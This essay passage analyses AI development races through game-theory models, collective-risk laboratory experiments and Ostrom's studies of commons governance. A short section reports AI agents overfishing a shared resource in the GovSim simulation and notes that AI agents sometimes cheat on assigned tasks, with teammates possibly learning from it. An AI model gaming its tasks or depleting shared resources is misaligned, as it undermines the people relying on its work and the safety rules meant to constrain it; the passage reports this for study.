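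AI developers are badly placed on this point because no one can name the capability level at which an AI system would escape control. A developer can always tell itself that the next model is probably still safe. In another respect, they may be better placed than the countries in Barrett's model, where each country's emission cuts are a small part of the total. In many models of the AI race, the danger depends on the most advanced system in existence, so a developer that is clearly ahead decides by itself how far that frontier moves.

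In *The Tragedy of the AI Commons*, LaCroix and Mohseni simulated how cooperative and uncooperative strategies spread when chance also affects the outcome. They concluded that developers should look for agreement in small groups whose members give up little by cooperating and think the risk of failure is high.

### Racing to the Precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models teams that, unlike Barrett's countries, can defeat one another. Each of n teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ, and then chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. If the winner's safety level is 0.7, its project has a 70 percent chance of success and a 30 percent chance of disaster for everyone.

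A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At an enmity of 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and at an enmity of 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that nobody knows any team's capability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety, s, by a tiny amount raises its chance of winning by that amount divided by μ. Winning in place of a rival is worth se. Against this, the team adds risk to a race it had a 1/n chance of winning anyway. The gain and the loss balance when

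s = μ/(en),

or at full safety if this comes to more than 1. Safety falls as enmity or the number of teams rises. It rises with μ, because when talent and resources matter more, cutting corners gains a team less ground.

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the game for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster when μ is 1.

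| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Lower enmity always reduces the risk of disaster. In every row of the table, teams are safest when they know no one's capability, including their own. A team that knows it is weak has reason to take more risk, and so does a leader that sees a rival close behind. When all capabilities are public, the winner's safety level equals its lead divided by the enmity, so at an enmity of 1, a leader ahead by 0.3 takes a 70 percent risk of disaster. But at an enmity of 0.5, the teams in the table are safer when all capabilities are public than when each team knows only its own.

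Extra teams can also make the race safer, as an exception to the general pattern, if each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal. With μ at 6 and enmity at 0.5, the chance of disaster is about 2 percent for two teams and 0.5 percent for five. Only weak teams take risks here, and a weak team is less likely to win against more opponents.

In 2024, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager studied how uncertainty about rivals' unequal capabilities affects investment in safety.

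The bleak figures in the top rows assume an enmity of 1, the extreme case in which a disaster leaves a losing team no worse off, so the teams have no common interest in avoiding one. Enmity falls as the disaster gets worse. Suppose a team values winning at 10 points, a rival's success at 0 and a disaster at −10. On the model's scale from 0 to 1, that is an enmity of 0.5, and five teams with no information would run a 60 percent risk. If the disaster is worth −90, the rival's success looks almost as good as winning by comparison. Enmity is then 0.1, and the same five teams would choose full safety. A worse catastrophe therefore deters teams in this model, provided they would rather lose the race than suffer it.

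### Rivals that can respond

The teams in *Racing to the Precipice* choose once and can't react to each other. In two models from 2026, firms can watch their rivals and change their decisions.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* models two firms that know how far they can advance safely. Safety research raises this limit at a steady speed, slower than the firms' maximum, and disaster is possible only when the leading firm exceeds it. A firm's profit grows with its own capability and shrinks with its rival's. The firms' behavior depends on how hazardous racing would be. In one example, a firm's profit rises at a rate of 2 per unit of its own progress and falls at a rate of 1 per unit of its rival's, and safety advances at half the maximum speed. If the hazard is below 0.5, the firms can't sustain a lasting joint slowdown at the safety limit. Above 1, mutual racing is no longer stable, because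 even a firm facing a reckless rival would gain from slowing down for a while. Between these values, both racing and keeping pace with safety are stable.

The middle range looks very much like Barrett's coordination game, and the difficulty is again in slowing down first. At a hazard of 0.9, a leader whose rival keeps racing gets 0.3396 for each unit of its starting profit if it slows down and 0.3448 if it races. That difference of under 2 percent is enough to keep the leader racing, although both firms would be better off if they slowed down together.

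In *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), disaster instead strikes when the frontier crosses a threshold that nobody can locate. Two firms that can observe each other still cooperate surprisingly well, although Barrett's reasoning implies that this uncertainty should prevent cooperation. If the risk is high compared with the profit from further progress, each firm wants to stop as long as the other does. When one stops, its rival sees this and stops too, because it has nobody left to outrun.

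In one example, for each unit of current profit, stopping together is worth 10, racing forever about 1.18, and stopping alone beside a rival that never notices about 0.74. A firm that stops first is therefore betting that its rival will notice before disaster strikes. Racing forever can be stable only if news of the stop takes more than 15 units of time to arrive, on average. Disaster would arrive after an average of one unit of racing, so with an average delay of 15 units the news has only about a 6 percent chance of arriving first. Stopping first still breaks even at that delay because stopping together is worth so much more than racing.

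When firms distrust each other, better monitoring can make it harder for them to stop before it makes it easier. Suppose each firm thinks there is only about an 8 percent chance that its rival would ever stop. If news of a stop travels slowly, the two can still agree to stop on the same date. If news travels faster, each is tempted to keep going until it has proof that the other has stopped, and the agreement fails. Stopping first is worthwhile only when news travels very fast.

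Stopping is also permanent in the model. A real company that pauses can start again, so its rivals have less reason to trust that the pause will last, and a truce is probably less likely in reality than in the model.

These findings are consistent with Armstrong and colleagues' warning about information. In Armstrong's model, teams learn how close the race is but can't respond to each other's choices, so the information only makes a nervous leader hurry. By contrast, Fudenberg and Koh's firms learn what a rival has just done and can respond in kind.

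Gan considers a third kind of openness, in which every lab immediately publishes its findings on capabilities. All labs then work from the same frontier and none can get ahead, so they slow to the pace they would have chosen as a group. Gan notes that in practice labs publish late and incompletely, and that their findings also reach foreign rivals.

Gan's larger aim is to measure how much each cause contributes to the race. In the main scenario, three racing labs get through the most dangerous stretch of AI development in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. A shared rule on research spending would stretch this to 69 months and cut the chance to about 4 percent. Part of the gap arises because each lab ignores the danger it creates for the others, and the rest because the labs compete for a commercial prize. Competition for the prize accounts for 65 percent of the gap, averaged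 over the two orders in which the causes can be removed. Its share is 44 percent if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75.

These shares warrant some caution because they depend on assumptions. Gan takes the speed and danger of the race from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and assumes that racing labs would put half their computing power into capability research. The other forces in the model are too weak to produce so much haste, so Gan sets the strength of competition at whatever level accounts for the rest. The model shows how strong competition would have to be to produce such a race, but it doesn't establish whether competition is that strong.

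### Does a worse disaster deter anyone?

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that the size of the catastrophe does not affect a race once it is under way. Each player faces the same loss whatever it does, so the loss cancels out when the player compares its options.

In an example with invented numbers, two developers are close to deploying a dangerous system. Whoever deploys first has an 80 percent chance of winning a prize worth 100 and a 20 percent chance of causing a disaster in which each loses D. The other developer gets no prize. A developer that deploys first can expect 80 − 0.2D, while one that waits and sees its rival deploy can expect −0.2D. Deploying first is better by 80 points, whether D is 10 or 10 million. When D is above 400, even the developer that deploys first expects a net loss, but it still deploys. Tan calls this the "suicide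 region", and it grows as the disaster gets worse. The result doesn't depend on impatience, so it adds to Growiec and Prettner's worry about warnings of doom.

A developer in this position faces the rival's deployment as a background hazard, because waiting does not make disaster less likely. Suppose instead there is a one-in-ten chance that the rival will also hold back, in which case neither gains or loses anything. Waiting is then worth −0.18D and becomes the better choice once D exceeds 4,000. The threat of disaster can again deter deployment, but the disaster has to be enormous because restraint has so small a chance of preventing it.

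Disagreement about this chance seems to explain much of the dispute over which game AI developers are playing. Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, find that mutual restraint becomes stable once the cost of a misaligned system exceeds the advantage of being first. Tan explains the difference by saying that their players can still choose whether to start a race, while his expect the rival to press on by default. Katzke and Futerman, in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), likewise describe the race to superintelligence as a problem of trust, in which states would prefer to hold back if they were confident that others would too. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that racing makes opponents more likely to race, which would mean that a developer that races because it thinks its rival inevitably will may be helping to cause the rival's racing.

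*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the United States and China, starting from a single-round prisoner's dilemma. The dominant outcome is mutual sabotage, even though cooperation would bring the most economic growth.

In Barrett's treaty game and in the five AI race models compared below, the catastrophe strikes everyone, including whoever caused it. The catastrophe can deter a player only if it would harm that player too. If one of Barrett's ten countries could shelter from the disaster, it would gain 98 points by deserting, however much the others lost. The models differ on how the loser fares when somebody else wins safely, and on whether the players know where the danger begins.

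| Model | The loser's position if a rival wins safely | Where danger begins | What drives the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barrett, known threshold | Nobody wins or loses | At a known point | Any shortfall brings the whole loss |
| Barrett, uncertain threshold | Nobody wins or loses | Somewhere in a range | A small shortfall adds only a small risk |
| Armstrong and colleagues | Worse the greater the enmity | Risk rises as safety falls | How much teams mind losing |
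| *Cooperating against Catastrophe* | Lower profits | At a known, moving line | Hazard compared with the profit from progress |
| Fudenberg and Koh | Lower profits | At an unknown point | Whether a rival notices a stop in time |
| Gan | Misses the prize | Risk rises with capability and speed | Strength of the contest |
| Tan | Almost nothing | Deployment may bring ruin | Waiting doesn't reduce the danger |

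Fear of catastrophe restrains players most reliably when they can bear to lose and their own restraint clearly lowers the risk. In Tan's case, losing means total defeat and a player's restraint does not clearly lower the risk. Real developers are probably somewhere between these two cases. A company that comes second in the AI market today still has customers and revenue, so its position is closer to the lower profits in Fudenberg and Koh's models than to total defeat. But a developer may expect that losing the last stage of the race would mean total defeat, and this expectation is enough to make it behave as Tan describes.

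Tan proposes two remedies. One is to make a developer privately liable for the harm it causes, up to twice the loss that each player would suffer in the two-player game. The other is to share the prize, so that coming second is less bad. Nobody could collect damages after a terminal catastrophe, but Tan argues that a developer can't know in advance whether its failure would be survivable, so liability for a smaller disaster should also discourage the conduct that leads to the largest. That works only if the developer thinks a survivable failure is reasonably likely. Sharing the prize doesn't depend on any failure, but the winner has to be willing, or compelled, to share it after winning.

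## Laboratory experiments on avoiding a shared loss

Barrett's climate treaty model predicts that people who face a shared loss will cooperate if they know how much restraint will prevent it, but will struggle to cooperate otherwise. Researchers can test this with volunteers and modest sums of money. They can also use these experiments to test some of Ostrom's mechanisms, including reputation and sanctions, on groups trying to prevent a disaster.

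### A game that half the groups lost

Milinski and colleagues introduced the standard game in *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (2008). Six students each start with €40. In each of ten rounds, every player anonymously pays €0, €2 or €4 into a common account. If the account holds at least €120 at the end, the players keep whatever they have not paid in. If it holds less, they lose their remaining money with a probability they know from the start. Ten groups played with a 90 percent chance of loss, ten with 50 percent and ten with 10 percent.

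A player who pays an equal share of the target spends €20 and keeps €20. If nobody pays, each player can expect to keep €4 when the chance of loss is 90 percent, €20 when it is 50 percent and €36 when it is 10 percent. The groups facing a 10 percent chance therefore had good reason to risk the loss, and none of them reached the target. One of the ten groups facing a 50 percent chance reached it. At 90 percent, players could expect to keep five times as much by sharing the target equally as by all paying nothing, yet only five of the ten groups reached it.

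Barrett attributed these failures to a lack of communication. In the experiment, as in his treaty game, everyone paying and nobody paying are both stable outcomes. The students could see what others had paid in earlier rounds, but they couldn't discuss what to do next.

In *Inequality, communication, and the avoidance of disastrous climate change*, Tavoni, Dannenberg and colleagues (2011) let players in half of the groups make nonbinding pledges. The target was again €120, with a 50 percent chance of loss if a group missed it. A computer made everyone's payments in the first three rounds. Players in the pledge groups could then announce twice how much they intended to pay. Five of ten groups succeeded without pledges and seven of ten with them.

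In another version, the computer's early payments left three players in each group with €40 and the other three with €28. This inequality made cooperation harder. Two of ten groups succeeded without pledges and six of ten with them. Ten groups is a small sample, so neither improvement is strong evidence by itself. But the players took their promises seriously. In the groups that started equal, members pledged an average total of €29.60 for the last three rounds and paid €30.

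Rich players also gave more early on in the groups that later succeeded. In the first round in which they could choose, they paid an average of €3.17 in those groups and €2.06 in groups that failed. This suggests that a leading AI developer might help others to hold back by visibly slowing down first. However, that developer would risk losing its lead to a rival, while the rich players faced no such risk.

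Wang, Jusup and colleagues (2020), in *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks*, found a similar benefit from even simpler communication. They recruited 351 students in Kunming, China. Between rounds, players in some groups answered up to five yes-or-no questions, such as whether they expected to reach the target, and could see one another's answers. The approximate success rates were as follows.

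| Group size | Without communication | With communication |
|---|---|---|
| 3 players | Just over 50% | Over 90% |
| 7 players | Just over 30% | About 60% |
| 11 players | About 10% | About 20% |

Among groups that could not communicate, those that failed tended to fall behind early and then give up. Groups that could communicate kept trying, and those that failed usually came close. Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment in northern China and then with volunteers from 33 countries, and got much the same results. A group of six AI companies would be close in size to the seven-player groups, so on size alone the companies should have a reasonable chance of cooperating if they talk to each other.

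Success also seems to depend heavily on who plays and where. For *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation*, Vicens, Bueno-Guerra and colleagues (2018) ran the 2008 game at a public fair in Barcelona, with visitors aged 11 to 73. The chance of loss was 90 percent, and the researchers promised to plant trees with the money if a group reached the target. Every group did, including those whose members started with different amounts. Players also paid more than their fair share in the early rounds, whereas Milinski's students fell behind and had to catch up.

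It isn't clear why the fairgoers did so much better. They may have cared more about the trees, or they may have been in a cooperative mood. Whatever the reason, the success rate of one half in the 2008 experiment does not hold for all groups. The burden was also uneven in Barcelona, where players who started with €20 gave up about 71 percent of their money and those who started with €60 gave up about 47 percent.

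### How precisely players must know the danger

All of these groups knew the target. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), Barrett and Dannenberg found that players still cooperated when they knew the target but were unsure how much they would lose by missing it. Cooperation collapsed when they did not know the target.

Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, then tested how much uncertainty a group could tolerate, using 500 students in Germany in groups of ten. Each player could buy up to ten cheap poker chips for €0.10 each and up to ten expensive ones for €1 each. Every chip earned each member of the group €0.05, whoever bought it. If the group bought too few chips, each member lost €15. Each student also received €20 they couldn't spend on chips, so nobody could end up owing money.

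The number of chips needed was 150 for some groups. For others, a computer picked it at random from a range the players knew, after everyone had decided. Players first proposed a target for the group and pledged an amount of their own, but neither was binding. After five practice rounds with changing partners, they played the game once for real.

| Chips needed | Groups that made themselves completely safe | Players who paid at least what they had pledged | Average payoff if a group bought complete safety |
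|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% | €32.50 |
| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 | 80% | €32.25 |
| 140 to 160 | 0 of 10 | 55% | €32.00 |
| 135 to 165 | 0 of 10 | 46% | €31.75 |
| 100 to 200 | 0 of 10 | 18% | €30.00 |

The payoffs in the last column follow from the rules of the game. Players who bought no chips would each end up with €16, so even in the most uncertain version, a group could have nearly doubled its members' money by eliminating its risk of loss. All but one of the groups in that version made the loss certain, and the remaining group reduced its chance of loss by 7 percent.

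Cooperation broke down between the second and third rows of the table, as Barrett and Dannenberg had predicted. An expensive chip costs its buyer €0.95 after the €0.05 it returns. When the range is 145 to 155, each extra chip within the range lowers the chance of losing €15 by 10 percentage points, which is worth €1.50 to the buyer. When the range is 140 to 160, each chip lowers the chance by only 5 points, worth €0.75, so a selfish player stops buying. A chip is worth more than it costs only if the range is less than about 15.8 chips wide. The six groups in the second row that did not reach full safety still had at least a 30 percent chance of avoiding the loss.

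Talking helped players coordinate when they knew the threshold, but when it was very uncertain, most players made pledges and broke them. In a questionnaire, players facing little uncertainty mostly said they used pledges to show what they intended to pay, while those facing more uncertainty mostly said they used them to encourage others to pay. AI developers don't know where their own threshold lies, so their pledges to one another may be closer to encouragement than to statements of intent.

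It is less clear whether a rough estimate of the threshold is better than no estimate. *Collective action within an environment of unknown unknowns* (2024) notes that some studies find better results when groups know the probabilities of the possible thresholds, while others find no significant difference. In *Threshold ambiguity and sustainable resource management*, groups that knew only that a threshold existed cooperated about as well as groups that knew its range. Accurate but vague information about the danger may therefore do little good.

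### A warning halfway through

In real life, people may learn more about a danger as they approach it. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) tested whether such early warnings would restore cooperation. The 240 participants at an Australian university played in groups of six. Each had $40 and could contribute up to $4 a round for ten rounds. A group that fell short of the threshold was certain to lose 90 percent of its remaining money.

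Ten groups knew from the start that the threshold was $120. The other thirty knew only that it lay between $0 and $240, with every whole dollar amount equally likely. After five rounds, twenty of those thirty groups received a surprise message that narrowed the range, to $84–$156 for ten of them and to $108–$132 for the other ten.

| What the group knew | Average total paid | Groups that paid at least $120 | Average chance of avoiding the loss |
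|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly $120 | $119 | 9 of 10 | 90% |
| $0 to $240 throughout | $101 | 3 of 10 | 42% |
| Narrowed to $84–$156 | $109 | 4 of 10 | 38% |
| Narrowed to $108–$132 | $124 | 7 of 10 | 61% |

The wide warning made no significant difference. Groups given the narrow warning clearly paid more than groups given no warning. More of them also reached $120, seven out of ten compared with three out of ten, but with so few groups that difference could easily be due to chance. Hurlstone and colleagues think a larger experiment would probably have confirmed the difference.

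Even in the groups with the narrow warning, members typically aimed for a total of about $120, which left a 50 percent chance of disaster. Each player had then paid $20 and could expect to keep an average of $11. Another $2 each would have made the group safe and left every player with $18, but only two of the ten groups did this. People seem to have aimed for the middle of the range, although the sensible target was the top.

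Uncertainty did less harm in this experiment than in Barrett and Dannenberg's, where groups facing the widest range had almost no chance of avoiding the loss. Repetition may have helped, because players could see whether others were keeping their promises. Another difference is that the threshold here could be anywhere above $0, so every dollar contributed reduced the risk of loss, whereas in Barrett and Dannenberg's widest range, 100 to 200 chips, the first 100 chips did not reduce it.

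In a follow-up, the same researchers, Hurlstone, White and Newell, tested a harder kind of warning, in which players learned that the danger was closer than they had thought. *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points* had 750 participants, who played in groups of five with 40 tokens each. Some groups began with a threshold between 50 and 150 tokens and learned halfway through that it was now between 135 and 165, or between 145 and 155.

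Both warnings led groups to pay significantly more. They ended up paying about as much as groups that faced a high and uncertain threshold from the start. The warnings may therefore have helped groups pass the old average threshold of 100 but not the new one. Timing was part of the problem, because five players who each pay the maximum of 4 tokens for five rounds can add only 100 tokens. Even in the more precise version, a group needed to have paid at least 55 before the warning to be sure of safety.

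The follow-up only partly supports the usual finding about uncertainty. When the average threshold was 100, groups that knew it exactly did not contribute significantly more than groups that faced a range from 50 to 150. The difference appeared only when the average was 150 and players had to give up about three-quarters of their money. Uncertainty may therefore reduce contributions most when players must give up a large share of their money to avoid the loss.

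Participants in these experiments received warnings for free and all believed them, but information about a real threshold usually costs money. *The Conditional Value of Costly Information in Collective-Risk Dilemmas* (Fernández Domingos, Ichinose and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Xu and Stangenberg (2025) in which players could pay to learn the exact threshold privately. Groups did better when players could buy this information, and better still when others could see who had bought it.

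Fernández Domingos and colleagues, who count the spread of AI among the problems with this structure, studied the same choice in a model where people copy successful strategies. Cheap information improved a group's chances, but expensive information worsened them. If buyers shared what they learned with the group, cooperation became possible at lower levels of risk. False information was very damaging, especially when it came from well-connected members of a network, but people who had bought accurate information limited its spread. Testing AI systems for dangerous capabilities is a rough real-world counterpart to buying this information. At least in the model, publishing the results would help more than keeping them private.

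### Ostrom's tools in the laboratory

Ostrom thought people could address climate change at many levels at once, from households to international bodies, without waiting for a single global agreement. She called this polycentric. In *Economic experiments support Ostrom's polycentric approach to mitigating climate change*, Milinski and Marotzke (2022) tested the approach on 396 German students. Groups of nine had to collect €180 over ten rounds, with a 90 percent chance of losing everything if they failed.

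Some groups played as a single unit. Others were divided into three teams of three, and each member of a team that collected €60 earned a bonus of €8, even if the whole group failed. Members of a team that came close to €60 earned a smaller bonus. The groups with teams and bonuses collected significantly more and exceeded the target on average, whereas the undivided groups did not. This supports Ostrom's idea, but the comparison does not show how much the teams and the bonuses each contributed. A bonus that a group can collect before it knows whether the disaster will happen may be a more practical version of Tan's proposal to share the prize of an AI race.

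Another version let teams punish each other. If two members of a team voted to sanction another team, each member of the punishing team paid €0.50 and each member of the punished team lost €2. Players used this power about nine times per game, yet their groups paid no more towards the target than similar groups without sanctions.

The penalties failed largely because they also hit players who had done nothing wrong. Typically, one member of a team had paid nothing while the other two had paid their fair share. After a penalty, the freeloader paid more, but the fair members paid less than comparable players in groups without sanctions, and the two effects cancelled out. When both other teams punished a team, its payments rose to a fair level in the next round, but the improvement soon faded.

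These sanctions differed from the ones Ostrom admired, which fall on the person who broke the rule. The result is therefore weak evidence against graduated sanctions and better evidence against punishing groups for what one member did. A government that restricted every AI company in a rival country because of one reckless developer could provoke the same resentment among the careful companies.

Social norms worked better. *Evidence from a long-term experiment that collective risks change social norms* (Szekely, Lipari and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment in which 286 people played one round a day for 28 days. Each day, a computer sorted them into new groups of six and gave each person 100 points. A group had to collect 300 points or risk losing everything it had earned that day. The chance of loss was 90 percent for half of the experiment and 60 percent for the other half.

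Groups reached the threshold 75 percent of the time when the risk was high and 48 percent when it was low. Higher risk also produced stronger norms, meaning that people agreed more closely on what everyone should contribute and predicted each other's behaviour more accurately. These norms eroded less when the risk changed. On the last day, participants could punish others but gained nothing by doing so, and they punished people who contributed less than the fair share of 50 points much more harshly than people who contributed it.

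Participants seemed to be influenced more by what others thought was right than by what others did. They said they would pay an average of about 44 points if most of their group paid at least 50 but thought less was acceptable, and about 49 if most paid less than 50 but thought everyone should pay at least that much. Partners changed every day, so participants were not simply rewarding or punishing the same few players, as they would in the repeated games that in theory sustain cooperation.

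Gavrilets, Tverskoi and colleagues (2024), in *Co-evolution of behaviour and beliefs in social dilemmas*, reanalysed these data along with those from three other long experiments in Spain and China. They estimated that people's decisions tended to depend most on their own sense of what was right and least on financial gain. However, participants in the collective-risk experiments earned only about €21 for a month of play, and a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars may give money more weight.

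Reputation can help as well. *Reputation, a universal currency for human social interactions* describes an experiment in which students alternated between two games. In one, they could give money towards newspaper advertisements about climate protection, and in the other, a good reputation could earn them help from others. They gave substantially more towards the advertisements when the other players could see their donations. The donations did not have to reach a threshold, so the experiment shows that people will pay to look good, but not that this is enough to prevent a disaster.

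Groups that harvest a shared resource can also respond well to the threat of collapse. In *Potential Disasters Can Turn the Tragedy into Success* (2016), Lindahl, Crépin and Schill compared groups whose resource changed smoothly with groups whose resource would suddenly grow much more slowly if they took too much. The groups facing the sudden change managed their resource more efficiently. Lindahl and colleagues concluded that the threat led people to communicate more effectively, share more knowledge and commit more firmly to cooperation. Their experiment is the closest to the situation of Ostrom's villages. But *Collective action within an environment of unknown unknowns* reports studies in which users who did not know the threshold took too much.

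### Experiments with AI agents

Researchers have also put AI systems in the place of the human players. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti et al., 2024) introduced a simulation called GovSim. In one scenario, five AI agents fish in the same lake and talk to each other every month. Fish stocks recover if the agents leave enough behind and collapse if they don't. Most of the models tested ruined the resource, and even the best one preserved it in fewer than 54 percent of runs. Agents overfished more when they couldn't communicate.

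Curvo and colleagues repeated the main tests in 2025 and confirmed that large models did better than small ones. Small models needed a prompt to consider what would happen if everybody acted as they did. All of these models are now far behind the best available, so their failure rates are weak evidence about current systems.

AI agents also sometimes cheat on tasks people give them, and other agents on the same team may see them do it. Penalties may not affect these agents the way they affect villagers.

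The mild first penalties Ostrom describes work partly by reassuring everyone else that cheaters don't gain. An AI agent that sees a teammate's attempt fail might instead learn that cheating is possible. This is a conjecture, but if it is right, it would be a problem for a company that relies on large teams of agents to follow its safety rules. Companies might respond to a rival's cheating differently than agents would, since managers make that decision for different reasons.

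### What the games leave out

The stakes in all these experiments were small. Players typically earned around €20, and most were students. The experiment at the Barcelona fair showed how much results can change with different people in a different setting, and nobody has reason to think that a company's board would behave like the students or the fairgoers.

Small stakes also limit what the experiments can show about uncertainty. Barrett and Dannenberg's dividing line depends on the size of the loss compared with the cost of preventing it, so their results do not imply that people must always know a threshold to within a few percent. If each player had stood to lose €150 instead of €15, with the same prices for chips, the line would have been at a range about 158 chips wide. Even the groups facing a threshold between 100 and 200 would have had a selfish reason to keep a safe agreement. An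 AI catastrophe would be an enormous loss, so developers might tolerate more uncertainty than the students did, but holding back could also require them to give up far more.

In the collective-risk games, a player who paid nothing kept a little more money but could not gain control of the game or eliminate rivals. The students in McBride and Skaperdas's experiment could win permanently, but they could not ruin everyone. An AI race may combine a prize for the winner with a chance of disaster for all, so success in the collective-risk games probably overstates how well developers would cooperate.

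The experimenters also told players the chance of loss, and most players had little reason to doubt it. AI developers have no such figure and disagree widely about what it might be. Wang and colleagues' participants knew that a group that failed had a 50 percent chance of losing its money, but when asked whether the loss would happen, they answered yes about 61 percent of the time. This pessimism may have helped by encouraging players to pay more. Too much optimism could lead an AI developer to do less to prevent a catastrophe.

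Finally, players who lost their money in the "catastrophe" survived it, and could still collect a fee for attending and talk about what went wrong. Many had already practised the game, and Szekely's participants played it 28 times, with a chance to do better the next day. The experiments can show whether fear of a shared loss changes behaviour before the loss happens, as Barrett's theory concerns, but because no experimenter can make the threat real, they can't show how people behave when they believe a single failure would end everything.

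## What the record of real commons and nuclear weapons shows

People outside the laboratory have faced much higher stakes. Villagers have governed commons for centuries with their harvests at risk. Since 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb, nuclear-armed rivals have faced a danger that could permanently end their dealings. The villages provide the best evidence that commons governance works, but their mistakes were also the easiest to survive.

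### Rules that took centuries

Törbel is a village of about 600 people on a steep, dry slope in the Swiss canton of Valais. Its families own their gardens and grainfields privately and share the high summer pastures. The anthropologist Robert Netting studied the village, and Haller says his work strongly influenced the debate around Ostrom's book.

The rules in Törbel accumulated slowly, according to the dates that Ostrom (1990) takes from Netting. Documents about land rights there go back to 1224. In 1483 the residents formed an association to regulate the pastures, forests and waste land, and ruled that an outsider who bought land in the village gained no right to the commons. An inventory of 1507 recorded the boundaries. Regulations of 1517 barred citizens from sending more cows to the summer pasture than they could feed over the winter. Netting found villagers still enforcing that rule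 more than four centuries later.

The rule lasted partly because it is easy to check. Someone has to count the cows on arrival anyway, since each family's share of the summer's cheese depends on how many it sent. A local official could fine anyone over the limit and keep half the money. If the limit had been too high, the grass would probably have thinned over a few summers, and the association, which met every year, could have lowered it.

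In Valencia, 84 irrigators met in May 1435 to approve rules for two canals. They settled who had a right to water, how to share it in good and bad years, and what fines to charge. Many of these rules were old customs, some from before the Christian conquest of the city in 1238. Farmers there have met to revise their rules for at least 550 years, and probably for nearly 1,000.

Mistakes on the canals come to light quickly. In ordinary dry periods, water passes from farm to farm in a fixed order, and a farmer who isn't ready at the gate waits for the next rotation. A water court meets on Thursday mornings outside the cathedral, hears disputes without lawyers and decides them on the spot. In extraordinary droughts, officials switch to rules that give water first to the crops that need it most.

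The system could also withstand considerable cheating. In the similar irrigation district of Castellón, guards and farmers brought 441 fines in 1443 and 499 in 1486. Ostrom estimated that the district's farmers had about 25,000 opportunities a year to steal water, against about 200 recorded thefts. Even if the guards missed three thefts out of four, farmers passed up about 97 percent of those opportunities. The usual fine was a few pennies, although stolen water could occasionally save a whole season's crop. A theft might badly hurt the neighbour downstream, but it did not destroy the river they shared.

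Ostrom thought it almost impossible to get such working rules right on the first try, or even after several. She distinguished them from deeper rules about who may change them and how. Because the deeper rules change less often, villagers can correct a bad quota without reconsidering who decides. But she didn't know how any of these arrangements began, and nobody knows how many attempts failed before the first surviving document.

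### Testing the eight principles

Ostrom drew her eight design principles from a small number of cases, so other researchers had to test how widely they held. Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás (2010), in *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management*, reviewed 91 later studies and scored each one's support for the principles from 1 to 5. The average was 3.73, a little below what they called moderately supportive. Most of the criticism came from theoretical papers.

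They also examined 77 individual cases, recording whether each principle was present and whether the users had managed their resource successfully over the long term. They split three of the principles in two. The success rates below are calculated from their counts.

| Principle | Successes where present | Successes where absent |
|---|---|---|
| Clear boundaries around the users | 31 of 39 | 2 of 24 |
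| Clear boundaries around the resource | 22 of 31 | 4 of 11 |
| Rules on taking fit local conditions | 20 of 25 | 0 of 5 |
| Benefits match contributions | 11 of 12 | 1 of 10 |
| Users can help change the rules | 20 of 27 | 6 of 22 |
| Monitors are present | 32 of 42 | 3 of 21 |
| Monitors are users or answer to them | 27 of 28 | 2 of 10 |
| Graduated sanctions | 13 of 20 | 4 of 16 |
| Quick, cheap settlement of disputes | 26 of 34 | 2 of 8 |
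| Outside governments accept the users' right to organise | 28 of 41 | 3 of 10 |
| Nested layers of organisation | 27 of 40 | 4 of 11 |

Every principle was associated with success more often than not. The evidence was strongest for monitors who answer to the users, which AI developers would find hard to copy while they keep their work secret from one another. The evidence for graduated sanctions was weaker, although commons that used them still had a much higher success rate. Some critics argue that people who trust each other don't need sanctions. One of them, Frances Cleaver, described villagers in Zimbabwe who preferred to spend their time negotiating agreement over water.

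These figures can't establish that the principles caused the successes. Few cases contained evidence on every principle, so each row of the table rests on a different set of cases. The condition of a commons may also affect how people govern it. A study of 95 community forests in India found that those with guards were in worse condition, apparently because villagers hired guards when their forest was already in trouble.

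Singleton and Taylor argued in 1992 that Ostrom's successful groups could adopt her principles because they were all communities of "mutually vulnerable actors". AI developers would be vulnerable to one another's accidents, but they lack the ties of church, school and marriage that can bind a small community. Cox and colleagues could not say whether the principles work on a larger scale, because they didn't analyse any large systems.

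### The commons that nobody could study

According to Berge and van Laerhoven (2011), Ostrom judged success by whether a resource system survived for a long time. This is sensible, but it favours groups whose early mistakes happened to be mild.

Suppose 100 villages share pastures and 80 of them ruin the grass within a generation. Five centuries later, a historian finds records from the remaining 20 showing that they all held annual meetings. The meetings may have saved those villages, but the historian can't tell, because the other 80 may have held meetings too and their records are gone.

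Ostrom and Cox and colleagues both reduced this problem by comparing successes with failures. In the first row of the table, for example, 30 of the 63 cases are failures. But even these failures left people who could describe them, so the record excludes any group whose first mistake killed everyone. It is therefore fairly good evidence that the principles help when errors are survivable, but almost no evidence about errors that aren't.

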